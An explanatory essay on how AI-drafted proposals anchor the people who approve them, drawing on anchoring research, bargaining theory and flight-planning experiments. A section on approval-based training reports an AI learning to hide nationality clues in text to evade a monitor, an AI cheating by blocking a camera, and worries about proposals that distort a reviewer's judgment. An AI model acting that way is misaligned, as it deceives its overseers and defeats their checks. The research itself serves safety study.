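# How AI-Proposed Plans Anchor the Decisions of the People Who Approve Them

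## What it means for an AI's proposal to anchor a decision

Anchoring occurs when a value or option that a person sees early influences their later judgment more than the information it provides justifies. Psychologists have studied it for half a century, mostly with numerical anchors. It is relevant to AI because much work now has two steps. An AI system produces a diagnosis, a plan or a draft (the proposal), and a person with the final say (the approver) accepts, edits or rejects it. If the proposal anchors the approver, the AI's output shapes a decision that is formally the approver's.

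Pathologists estimate by eye what share of the cells in a stained slice of tissue are tumour cells, because counting them takes too long for routine work. Their estimates vary a lot. The share matters because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work, and for direct DNA sequencing the threshold is 25%. If a pathologist guesses too high, a sample below the threshold can go to the laboratory, and the test can miss a mutation that the patient has (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026, *Stuck on Suggestions*).

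Now suppose the pathologist sees an AI's estimate before forming one. The true share is 18%, the pathologist would have written 20% unaided, and the software shows 32%. The pathologist decides that 32% is a bit high and records 27%, and the sample goes for sequencing. The pathologist has corrected the AI's estimate but still made the decision it supported. Whether this should be called "anchoring" depends on how much the AI's estimate was worth as evidence, which can't be determined from the recorded 27%.

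### The wheel of fortune

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used an uninformative number. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, then asked them to estimate it. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

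A wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so the whole 20-point gap counts as anchoring if the participants believed the spin was random. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, contrasts the spin with asking people whether Elvis Presley died before or after the age of 75, where a respondent might suspect that the questioner picked 75 for a reason.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that even a useless number influences people because they start at the anchor, adjust until they reach something plausible, and stop too soon. On this account, the pathologist adjusts down from 32 and stops at 27 because it is the first figure that seems plausible. The main rival explanation is selective accessibility, in which people test whether the anchor might be correct, and the test brings supporting evidence to mind. The pathologist looks for the tumour cells that would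 make 32 correct and finds some. *Anchoring Revisited* describes selective accessibility as the currently accepted account. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* notes that several studies failed to find any adjustment in the standard set-up, and that anchors work even when experimenters tell people to disregard them.

These accounts differ on whether giving people more time would reduce anchoring. If people stop adjusting too soon, more time ought to help, but if they search selectively, they may spend it finding more support for the anchor.

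*Anchoring Revisited* also lists numeric priming, in which large numbers bring other large numbers to mind, and a conversational account, in which people assume that whoever offers them a number is cooperating and has picked one near the truth. The conversational account is awkward to apply to AI because the assumption is usually correct. Developers do mean the number on the pathologist's screen to be near the truth.

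### Overreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong, whatever the cause, and some causes have little to do with anchoring. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested values for companies' carbon emissions against tables from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged. Saving effort is enough to explain this overreliance. The study also counted failures to change wrong suggestions separately from changes to right ones, since counting only the first would make a participant who distrusted every suggestion look like an excellent checker.

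Automation bias is the narrower error of following a machine's wrong output, or missing what the machine failed to flag, when one's own examination would have done better. Rosbach and colleagues counted an instance whenever a pathologist put a sample on the correct side of the 25% line without AI, then moved it to the other side after seeing a wrong AI figure. Knowable Magazine uses a separate term, automation complacency, for trusting a machine that has missed something. It quotes the radiologist Nina Kottler, who describes both as "letting the AI change the radiologist's level of suspicion without realizing it".

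Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias. The two overlap, but anchoring can occur without the AI error that automation bias requires. An approver can rely too heavily on a figure that happens to be right, and counting mistakes would not detect this.

### Weight of advice

To put a number on the pull, researchers commonly use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

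weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first says 30, sees an AI figure of 50 and settles on 40 has moved 10 of a possible 20 points, which gives a score of 0.5. Staying at 30 scores 0 and adopting 50 scores 1. Moving away from the advice to 25 scores −0.25, and overshooting it to 60 scores 1.5. Researchers often clip such scores to 0 or 1, which can hide how strongly people reacted. When the first estimate equals the advice, the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

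*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. They responded to quality, though perhaps less than they should. The two wheel groups saw numbers 55 points apart and gave estimates 20 points apart, a ratio of 0.36. That is uncomfortably close to the 37% for a neutrally described adviser, although the tasks differ too much to draw conclusions from the match.

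What would the right weight be? Suppose the person and the AI are both unbiased and make independent errors. Then the weight on the advice that minimises the expected squared error is

best weight = person's error variance ÷ (person's error variance + AI's error variance)

If the person and the AI are equally good estimators, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half the person's, its variance is a quarter as large and the best weight rises to 0.8. If the AI's typical error is twice the person's, the best weight falls to 0.2. A measured weight of 0.5 could therefore be too low, too high, or exactly right. Rosbach and colleagues report that the AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the pathologists' own earlier estimates, but that result alone does not show whether the pathologists deferred too little, too much, or the right amount.

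People can also give AI predictions too little weight, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, a separate mistake that leads them to count evidence twice when they and the AI share it.

The formula also requires a first estimate, which limits its use in the case at the start. A pathologist who sees the AI's figure before forming a view has no first estimate, so the weight of advice cannot be calculated in the situation where anchoring ought to be strongest. Rosbach and colleagues got round this by collecting unaided estimates, then showing the same images with the AI's figures two weeks later.

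### An experiment on student grades

Moving towards good advice is rational. Movement alone therefore cannot show bias, and a well-known experiment shows how easily the two get mixed up.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) modelled an approver who combines the facts of the case, the AI's output and a prior belief. Each contributes a ratio that shifts the odds towards one answer or the other, and the model raises each ratio to a power. An ideal reasoner uses a power of 1 for all three. Anchoring means using a power above 1 for the AI's output, which gives it too much weight. Nobody can observe this power directly, so Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI.

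They then recruited 47 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences, past failures and the parents' education. They practised on 15 cases, learning the right answer and the AI's prediction after each. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure. The AI was actually 66.5% accurate on the full set of test cases. The researchers also changed eight correct AI predictions to wrong ones among the 36 cases that participants then judged, so the predictions shown were 58.3% accurate. They wrote that they had overstated the accuracy to induce anchoring.

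On the eight flipped cases, participants disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence that more time weakens anchoring.

A second experiment, with 479 people, added a group that never saw the AI's predictions. This time the AI lacked three useful facts that the participants could see. Overall accuracy hardly differed: 61.9% for people alone, 60% for the AI alone, and between 61% and 61.9% for the groups that worked with it. But when the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its prediction, people working alone got 61.8% of cases right, while people who saw the prediction and had the same 25 seconds got 37.5% right.

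With only two possible answers, those figures convert directly. The AI's wrong answer came out 38.2% of the time when nobody had proposed it and 62.5% of the time when the AI had. The difference of 24 percentage points is a measure of leverage: how much likelier an outcome becomes because the AI proposed it, compared with the same person deciding without that proposal. (Random assignment to groups stands in for "the same person".)

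### Collins's objection

Collins accepts that the AI's errors made participants less accurate but denies that this shows a bias. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right 85% of the time, and its performance in the practice round was consistent with that. Participants could have avoided the loss only by ignoring the AI on exactly the cases it got wrong, without knowing which those were.

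The arithmetic is on Collins's side. Take a person who is right 62% of the time alone, and a case on which that person and the AI disagree. One of them must be right. If the AI is 85% accurate and the errors are independent, the chance that the AI is the one is

(0.85 × 0.38) ÷ (0.85 × 0.38 + 0.15 × 0.62) = 0.78

Anyone who believes the 85% figure should defer to the AI, unless something about the case makes them unusually sure of their own answer. With the AI's real accuracy of about 60%, the result drops to 0.48, close to even odds. The researchers scored participants using the real accuracy, even though the participants were relying on the 85% figure.

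The model allows the same confusion. Someone who believes the AI is 85% accurate lets each prediction shift the odds by a factor of 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. Someone who knows the accuracy is 66.5% should let it shift them by a factor of about 2. To behave like the first person, the second would have to raise that factor to a power of roughly 2.5, which counts as heavy anchoring in the model. Both would agree with the AI equally often, so the agreement rate can't show whether someone is reasoning correctly from the wrong accuracy or knows the right accuracy and gives the AI too much weight.

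Collins adds that seeing the AI's prediction helped people when it was right, and that whatever made them follow wrong predictions less also made them follow right ones less. Collins suspects that if the AI had really been 85% accurate, the complaint would have been that people followed it too little.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers may call a decision biased only if they gave the participant enough information to work out, at least in principle, what the best decision was. They checked 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that had drawn conclusions about flaws in human judgment. Only 10 met this standard, three of them only in some conditions. Even when participants had enough information, some of it was sometimes false, most often because researchers stated one accuracy for the model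 and then showed cases on which its accuracy was different.

Hullman and colleagues also distinguish between ways a decision can go wrong, including starting from the wrong beliefs and updating badly on new evidence. A false claim of 85% accuracy gives people the wrong starting beliefs, whereas anchoring, in the strict sense, means updating badly.

### How far the objection reaches

The student-grade experiment still shows 24 points of leverage despite the objection, because leverage does not depend on the approver's reasons. People who sensibly trust an overrated AI give its wrong answers as much influence as people who are anchored to them. Overrated AI also exists outside laboratories. Rastogi and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy can drop on cases unlike its training data, while the advertised figure stays the same.

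The effect of time is weaker evidence for anchoring than it first seems. Participants were given the same 85% claim whether they had 10 seconds or 25, so belief in the AI cannot by itself explain the difference. But people with only 10 seconds take in less about the student, which gives them good reason to rely more on the AI. Collins also notes that the result is only just statistically significant and that the researchers did not preregister their analysis.

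The objection is weak where it assumes that people follow an AI because of what they believe about its accuracy. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) (DGP stands for "data-generating process") reports a direct test of this assumption. Participants received AI recommendations of "over 21" or "under 21", and some were also told the AI's true accuracy for each kind. This information brought their beliefs about the AI closer to the truth but did not meaningfully change how they updated on its recommendations.

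If beliefs about accuracy guided people's decisions, showing them the accuracy figures should have changed those decisions somewhat. But participants who had the figures estimated the AI's accuracy on "over 21" recommendations at 70.9% on average, against 65.1% for those without them. A difference of about six points would barely change how a perfectly rational person behaves, so the null result is only mild evidence against Collins. It may be more telling that participants who were told "under 21" recommendations were 80% accurate afterwards estimated their accuracy at 62.2%. People do not take a stated accuracy at face value, and Rastogi's participants may not have believed the 85% figure either. If they did not, their deference is harder to justify.

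Fully answering the objection requires experiments in which the usefulness of the AI's proposal cannot explain the result. The wheel of fortune experiment did this by using a number that was useless as a guide to the answer. When the AI is useful, three comparisons can provide most of the evidence needed.

Approvers often agree with an AI because they would have reached the same answer anyway. In the second student-grade experiment, people who never saw the AI's predictions still matched them in 62.3% of cases. Measuring the AI's influence therefore requires comparing this baseline with the agreement rate among people who did see the predictions. Hullman and colleagues accept that random assignment shows the AI changed decisions, even in a study that told participants too little. It does not show that the change was a bias, since sensible use of information and anchoring both add to the difference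 between the groups.

**Seeded errors** are mistakes that experimenters put into the AI's output to see whether people catch them. They let researchers distinguish following the AI from being right, which otherwise coincide. Each seeded error also lowers the AI's real accuracy, so a researcher who keeps quoting the old figure recreates the problem that Collins found. Researchers can avoid this by stating the accuracy with the seeded errors included. It also helps to have the group without the AI judge the same cases, because missing a mistake is not evidence of undue influence if nobody would have caught it unaided.

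Researchers can test for anchoring by varying when people see the AI's proposal. Half the participants see it before they examine the case (AI-first), and half see it after forming their own judgment (person-first). Both groups end up with the same information and the same claim about the AI's accuracy. In Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so an ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion either way. If the proposal has more influence when it comes first, its accuracy cannot be the reason. *First Impressions* (2026) reports this effect for AI product summaries read before user reviews. The remaining innocent explanation is that people who already have an answer may spend less time on the case, which can be a reasonable tradeoff for a busy pathologist. Researchers who vary the order therefore also need to record how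 long people looked at the case.

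## What theory says the drafter of a plan can gain from an approver

The student-grade experiment found that the drafter had leverage, but it did not settle whether anyone had reasoned badly. Economists had reached a stronger result decades earlier, without considering AI. Whoever writes the only proposal under consideration can get more than the approver would have chosen, even if the approver is unbiased, well informed and free to refuse.

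### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) sets out the standard model. Its typical proposer is a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget and needs voters to pass it in a referendum. Each voter has a favourite level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level. The law sets the fallback if the vote fails, which might be last year's budget or no budget at all. The superintendent knows what the voters want and makes one proposal. Voters can only choose between it and the fallback, so the superintendent proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback. If proposals competed openly, the median voter's favourite would win instead.

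The same logic works with a single approver. Suppose all possible plans lie on a line, with no plan at 0, the approver's ideal plan at 4, and the drafter's ideal at 10. The approver cares only about distance from 4 and accepts a proposal when indifferent. A plan at 8 is as far from 4 as having no plan is, so the approver accepts anything up to 8. The drafter therefore proposes 8, which leaves the approver exactly as well off as with no plan and gives the drafter the whole benefit of having one.

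If the approver's ideal is v and the fallback is a lower point q, the highest proposal the approver will accept is 2v − q. With v at 4, improving the fallback from 0 to 2 lowers that limit from 8 to 6. Worsening it to −2 raises the limit to 10, and the drafter gets everything it wants. A manager who needs a plan in ten minutes and has nothing else written has the worse fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the replacement that voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, an expensive replacement can pass even though every voter would prefer a cheaper one. They apply the same reasoning to "zero-base" budgeting, a reform meant to restrain agencies by making them justify their budgets from nothing. They conclude that the reform may strengthen an agency if legislators can't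 accept a zero budget for it, because rejecting the agency's proposal now has a worse result.

### When the approver can edit

Unlike voters in a referendum, people who approve AI drafts can usually amend them, which limits what the drafter can gain. Suppose the approver can rewrite the plan into anything, and the effort of rewriting counts as a loss of 1.5 in the same units as distance. Moving the plan to 4, the approver's preferred point, then gives a total loss of 1.5, while refusing gives a loss of 4. The approver therefore accepts a draft only if it lies within 1.5 of 4, and the most the drafter can get falls from 8 to 5.5.

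The most a drafter can gain from an approver is the smaller of what the approver would lose under the fallback and the effort of editing the plan. If editing is easy, the drafter can gain little, however bad the fallback is.

Effort is only part of what discourages an approver from editing a draft. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) compared workplace AI in healthcare, finance and management. In healthcare, evaluating and overriding the AI was part of normal professional practice. In the management cases, employers expected workers to follow the recommendation, and a worker who departed from it had to justify doing so. Having to defend a change to a supervisor gives a worker a strong reason not to make it, even when the edit itself would take only thirty seconds.

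In both versions of the example, the approver signs every draft unchanged, so the approval rate can't show how much the drafter gains. The blog post *rubber stamp errors* notes that an approver who never refuses may have lost control to the drafter, but may also be powerful. The drafter knows a powerful approver would refuse an unacceptable draft, so it doesn't submit one.

### Adding anchoring

Nothing so far involves a bias. Now suppose that seeing a draft at p moves the approver's ideal a share k of the way from 4 towards p, and that the draft contains no information to justify the move. The share works like a weight of advice. The approver's ideal becomes

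4 + k(p − 4)

If the approver loses 1.5 by editing, the highest draft they accept is 4 + 1.5 ÷ (1 − k). With k at 0.25 that is 6, a modest gain over the 5.5 they accept when k is 0.

Anchoring helps the drafter much more when the approver can't edit. The limit is then 8(1 − k) ÷ (1 − 2k), for k below one half. A pull of 0.1 raises it from 8 to 9, and a pull of one sixth raises it to 10, the drafter's ideal. The effect is large because moving the approver's ideal towards the draft also moves it away from the fallback, which makes refusing look worse.

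Anchoring can also leave an approver worse off than with no plan, which never happens to an unbiased approver who knows what the plan contains. The approver with a pull of 0.1 accepts a plan at 9, which is 5 away from the original ideal, while the outcome with no plan is only 4 away.

Anchoring also makes extreme drafts worth writing. An unbiased approver rewrites an extreme draft to 4, so the drafter gains nothing. With k at 0.25, the approver rewrites a draft at 14 to 6.5, which is better for the drafter than the 6 it could get with an acceptable draft. This assumes the pull stays proportional even for extreme drafts, which is doubtful.

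Proposal power and anchoring can produce identical results. An unbiased approver with an editing cost of 1.5 ends up with a plan at 5.5. An anchored approver who can edit for free, and who sees a draft at 10, also ends up at 5.5 if k is 0.25. The first would still rather have 4 and doesn't think the change is worth the trouble. The second believes that 5.5 is right. Cheaper editing would help only the first, so an experimenter can separate the two by making edits free, or by asking approvers what they would ideally want. (Any pull that remains could still be sensible use of information in the draft.)

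Proposal power can also come from the options a drafter leaves out, because the approver never sees them. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas came up.

### Approvers who cannot judge the plan

The approver in the example knows exactly what the draft proposes, but someone who approves a long technical plan may not. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows that a rational approver responds to this ignorance with distrust, so it may not help the drafter.

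In their example, the proposer privately sees several workable policies and picks one to propose. Each policy has a number x, drawn at random with an average of 1. The policy is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the approver, and rejecting it leaves both with 0. A random policy is good for both sides on average. But if the approver can never evaluate the choice, the proposer will offer the policy with the highest x. With three policies, the highest x averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, so the approver still gains on average by saying yes. A fourth policy raises that average to 2.08, so the approver should refuse everything.

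With eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the approver can evaluate the proposal, the proposer offers a policy that is good for both sides 84% of the time. Approvers who can't evaluate the proposal accept it 17% of the time, and 34% of proposals pass overall. Both sides would do better if the policy were picked at random instead of by the proposer.

These approvers ask why they are seeing this plan and not another. An approver who accepted every proposal unread would give a drafter with eight policies an average of 2.72 and lose 0.72. So the drafter gains from an approver's ignorance mainly when the approver doesn't think about how the drafter chose the plan. Asking for alternatives can help, though Ali and colleagues find that a narrow menu can make agreement less likely than a single proposal does.

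The drafter usually writes the plan's explanation too. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) considers an approver who is unsure which plan is best. If the fallback is 0 and the approver's loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal plan, the approver accepts anything up to twice the expected ideal. An explanation that raises the expected ideal from 4 to 5 therefore raises the limit from 8 to 10. If the expected ideal is already 5, the drafter should propose 10 without giving an explanation.

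A strategic drafter can plan for the obvious remedy, a second opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser who knows that the user may also ask a personal AI, and who adjusts the recommendation to offset the AI's expected reply. The adviser does worst when the chance of a second opinion is intermediate, because the same recommendation then has to work whether or not the user consults the AI.

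### Many drafts

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the formal right to decide from real control over decisions. They list overload and urgency among the factors that give subordinates more real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the distinction to AI: a system that supplies the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

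In the editing example, someone who approves 100 drafts a week, each 1.5 from ideal, loses 150 in total without ever seeing a draft worth fixing. Editing also takes more effort when approvers are tired, so drafts can be even further from ideal before they are worth fixing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) therefore says designers need to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

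The approver can also benefit from a large number of drafts. Rewriting the AI's standing instructions might take 20 units of effort, which is far too much to fix one draft but little for fixing 100. Ali and colleagues analyse another strategy, in which the approver commits to refusing some acceptable proposals to get better ones. This makes more sense when another draft is always coming.

### What the simple model assumes

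The drafter in the example knows that the approver's ideal is 4. Suppose instead that the drafter knows only that the ideal is equally likely to be 3 or 4, and that the approver can't edit the draft. A draft at 8 now passes half the time, for an average result of 4, while a draft at 6 always passes, so a drafter who wants the highest average result proposes 6. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that uncertainty can weaken the proposer much more than this. Under some conditions, the proposer does best by letting the approver choose anything between the fallback and the proposer's own ideal, which removes most of the proposer's power. The paper also finds that proposers offer less choice when they expect more agreement. An AI with a long record of what its user approves would know more than the proposer in the paper, and would have less reason to leave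 options open.

Real plans also vary in more than one way. An approver may check the budget closely but skim the schedule, so the effort of editing differs from line to line. The drafter has the most freedom to depart from the approver's preferences where checking is most tedious.

The assumption that the drafter strategically pursues an ideal of 10 fits AI least well, because an AI system may have no such aim. Without one, it has no reason to draft at the edge of the range the approver will accept. But any slant that stays within that range still survives, whatever caused it. With an editing cost of 1.5, the approver leaves every draft between 2.5 and 5.5 unchanged, and anchoring with k at 0.25 widens the range to between 2 and 6.

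### Approval as a training signal

Some AI alignment researchers want to use approval to shape what an AI learns to propose, as well as to check finished plans. In the example, an AI that maximised the approver's rating would draft at 4, because the approver rates plans lower the further they are from 4. The conflict of interest would then disappear.

Paul Christiano proposed an "approval-directed" agent, which takes whichever action its human operator would rate highest after reflection. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he argues that judging an action demands far less of the operator than judging a future. The operator needs to know everything the AI knows, but no more than that. If a diamond is in one of two boxes, the operator has to work out which box is more likely to hold it given the AI's evidence, not which box actually does.

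That is still a lot to ask of an approver. Christiano suggests that other AI systems could help the operator reach this level of understanding, but says it is an open question whether they would succeed. The same essay describes an extreme form of anchoring. If training rewards an AI for approval, the AI may produce proposals where "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment". Christiano reports that some safety researchers consider this problem fatal. Ordinary anchoring is milder. It would make a draft at 8 look 3 away from ideal when it is really 4 away. This weakens the training signal, but 4 is still the best place to draft.

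In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) put a version of approval-based training into practice at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an AI for the results of a whole sequence of steps, so the AI can learn to use early steps to set up a high score that its designers would not want. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains each step only on its own reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must not base that judgment on what happened afterwards.

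One test of MONA used simulated loan applications. An AI had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the AI learned to hide clues to nationality in the rewritten text, evaded a monitor and scored almost perfectly. With MONA, it scored about 70%, the best possible score without nationality.

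MONA rests on the assumption that people can judge one step more reliably than a long plan, though they may still misjudge a step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the AI keeps an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, which it could do by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. MONA does remove the incentive to act now in ways that make later approvals more likely.

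A reader of *MONA*, a blog post about the work by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, asked whether the AI wouldn't learn actions that look good to the judges and accomplish nothing. Shah replied that an overseer might carelessly approve a click on the wrong link while the AI was booking a restaurant, but would then approve going back, so the result would be inefficient rather than useless. Another commenter argued that it is easier to win undeserved approval for the result of a weeks-long task than for a single step. Both replies work for scattered mistakes that the overseer can notice at the next step, but they work less well for anchoring, which would push successive judgments in the same direction if successive drafts lean the same way.

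What the drafter can gain also depends on how the overseer forms the judgment. Farquhar and colleagues trained an AI to write loan summaries and scored each one by letting a fixed copy of the AI make the loan decision from it. The trained AI learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the copy based its decisions on that signal. They warn that a similar incentive would arise if a human overseer finished the task and the AI could influence that person's choices. One of the safest options they list is for overseers to work out how they would complete the task themselves and approve only steps that help with that. It is also the most restrictive, because the AI can't gain approval for a good plan that the overseer couldn't have carried out.

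An unreliable approver can also make the AI much less useful. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repeated another of the original tests, but replaced the ideal approver with one that had learned from examples. In this test, the AI should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the best run, the AI never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the ideal approver. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the AI may have had too little training to learn either the task or the cheat.

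## Experiments in which a computer proposes the whole plan

How much a drafter can gain from an approver depends partly on facts that can't be derived from theory, such as how often approvers notice a flaw and whether they look for other plans at all. To find out, researchers have had computers propose complete plans to people who were free to choose differently. The plans included flight routes, predictions of an enemy's moves, and lists of steps for paying a credit card bill.

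### Thirty pilots and a route between two storms

Airline crews often have to change their route mid-flight because of weather, traffic or a mechanical fault. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave this job to 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They used a computer that displayed the plane's position, its planned route, the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. For any route on the screen, the program calculated the arrival time and remaining fuel.

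The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the program. With the sketching version, pilots built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The on-request version also let pilots set the most turbulence and rain they would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and, as soon as the case began, also displayed a computer-generated route designed to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain. The researchers told these pilots that they could accept the computer's route, keep the original one or develop their own.

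Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, with widespread thunderstorms. The automatic version proposed an eastern route between two large, severe storms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have merged. The program did not account for this risk because it treated the forecast as certain. A western route was better, and the researchers had picked the case because the computer's suggestion was poor.

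One of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could request a route and four of the ten who saw one automatically. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan.

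The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, a gap at least this large would turn up about 30% of the time if the version of the program made no difference (p ≈ 0.30). The best estimate of the computer's effect is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 60. Seven of the ten pilots in the automatic group would have had to choose the eastern route for the difference to reach the usual 5% level, given that one in ten chose it in the other group.

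### How the pilots came to accept it

The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and the program displayed every route they tried. These records are more informative than the final count because they rule out the obvious explanation, that pilots stopped thinking once they saw a route on the screen.

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those who could request a route. So at least three of the four pilots in the automatic group who accepted the computer's poor route had compared it with another route.

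Several of these pilots noted the computer's eastern route on the screen, came up with a western one, and checked it for turbulence. They found a moderate amount at some altitudes in the last third of the flight and rejected the western route. Having no other plausible route in mind, they went back to the computer's. Their comments gave no sign that they had considered what would happen to the eastern route if the forecast was wrong. One said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen.

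Turbulence was an unlucky test to pick because the computer had searched for a route with no forecast turbulence, so almost any alternative would look worse. The eastern route's weakness was that it passed close to storms that might move, and the program did not calculate that risk.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the fallback is separate from the proposal, but for these pilots the proposal was the fallback. The pilots looked for a reason to reject the western route and stopped when they found one, but they did not look as hard for a reason to reject the eastern one.

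People often reject an option because it fails on a single criterion, a shortcut psychologists call elimination by aspects. It can produce a bad plan without a computer's help. The one sketching pilot who flew east chose one leg at a time, each time moving away from the nearest storm, and never compared whole routes. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. In the automatic group, pilots who used the shortcut to reject the western route already had a poor plan on the screen.

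Layton and colleagues think the label "overreliance" is too shallow to explain these results. They prefer to examine what each version of the program led pilots to look at. Their clearest example comes from a case in which the computer's route was perfectly good.

### The same pilots when the computer was right

Case 1 was a flight from Portland to the Chicago area with a line of thunderstorms across the route. All 30 pilots went north of the storms. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group and nine of the ten in the on-request group took the exact route the computer had found. Only two of the ten in the sketching group did, while six flew farther from the storms.

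The routes split at one navigation point, where the plane could either turn towards its destination or stay north for another leg. Pilots who were sketching a route had to zoom in on the map there to choose the next leg, and could see how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. Several then wondered aloud whether the storm might move further north. The 18 pilots who accepted the computer's route had mostly looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine.

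The share of pilots choosing the computer's route was 70 percentage points higher in the automatic group than in the sketching group, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p of about 0.005). This is the experiment's strongest statistical evidence of leverage, and nobody made a mistake. Some of the gap exists because there are many sensible routes around a storm, so pilots drawing their own are unlikely to match the computer's, but that still counts as leverage.

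Layton and colleagues had not predicted the result. They admit they had overlooked the uncertainty of the forecast in Case 1, much as the pilots in the automatic group did.

In Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, the computer's proposal protected pilots from an error. A southern route was tempting because the storm looked smaller there, but it had headwinds, while the northern route had tailwinds. All ten pilots in the automatic group went north, as did nine of those in the on-request group. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots never looked at the winds. The automatic group's 40-point advantage over the sketching group is larger than the 30-point harm in Case 3, but it isn't conclusive either (p of about 0.09).

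Case 4 had no clearly right answer. The computer's northern route from Albuquerque to New Orleans saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but it passed on the side the storm was moving towards, which pilots normally avoid. Seven pilots in the automatic group chose the northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups.

The table gives the number of pilots out of ten, in the order sketching, on-request, automatic. For Cases 2 and 4, it counts every pilot who went around the storm on the same side as the computer's route.

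| Case | The computer's route | Pilots who chose it | Pilots who worked out more than one kind of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable | 2, 9, 9 | 4, 0, 0 |
| 2 | The most efficient | 6, 9, 10 | 8, 5, 4 |
| 3 | Poor | 1, 3, 4 | 5, 3, 9 |
| 4 | Efficient, with some risk | 5, 5, 7 | 6, 5, 9 |

Pilots in the automatic group explored more in the two harder cases than in the two easier ones, so they were not accepting routes blindly. Before Case 3, they had seen the computer propose two good routes. Some of their willingness to accept the third may therefore have been justified trust in the program, and the experiment can't separate that trust from anchoring because all the pilots saw the cases in the same order. Collins's objection to the student-grade experiment applies less here, since the pilots were given no false accuracy figure and could see the storms on the screen.

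The results suggest that who constructed the plan mattered more than whether the computer showed it automatically. The number of pilots who chose the computer's route was the same in the automatic and on-request versions in Case 1, and differed by one pilot in Case 2, one in Case 3 and two in Case 4. In the first three cases, both groups differed more from the pilots who had to build a route leg by leg than from each other.

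### The repeat with dispatchers

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who share flight planning with crews. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, drew on both groups of participants and concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation can change how that person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence the person towards a poor decision.

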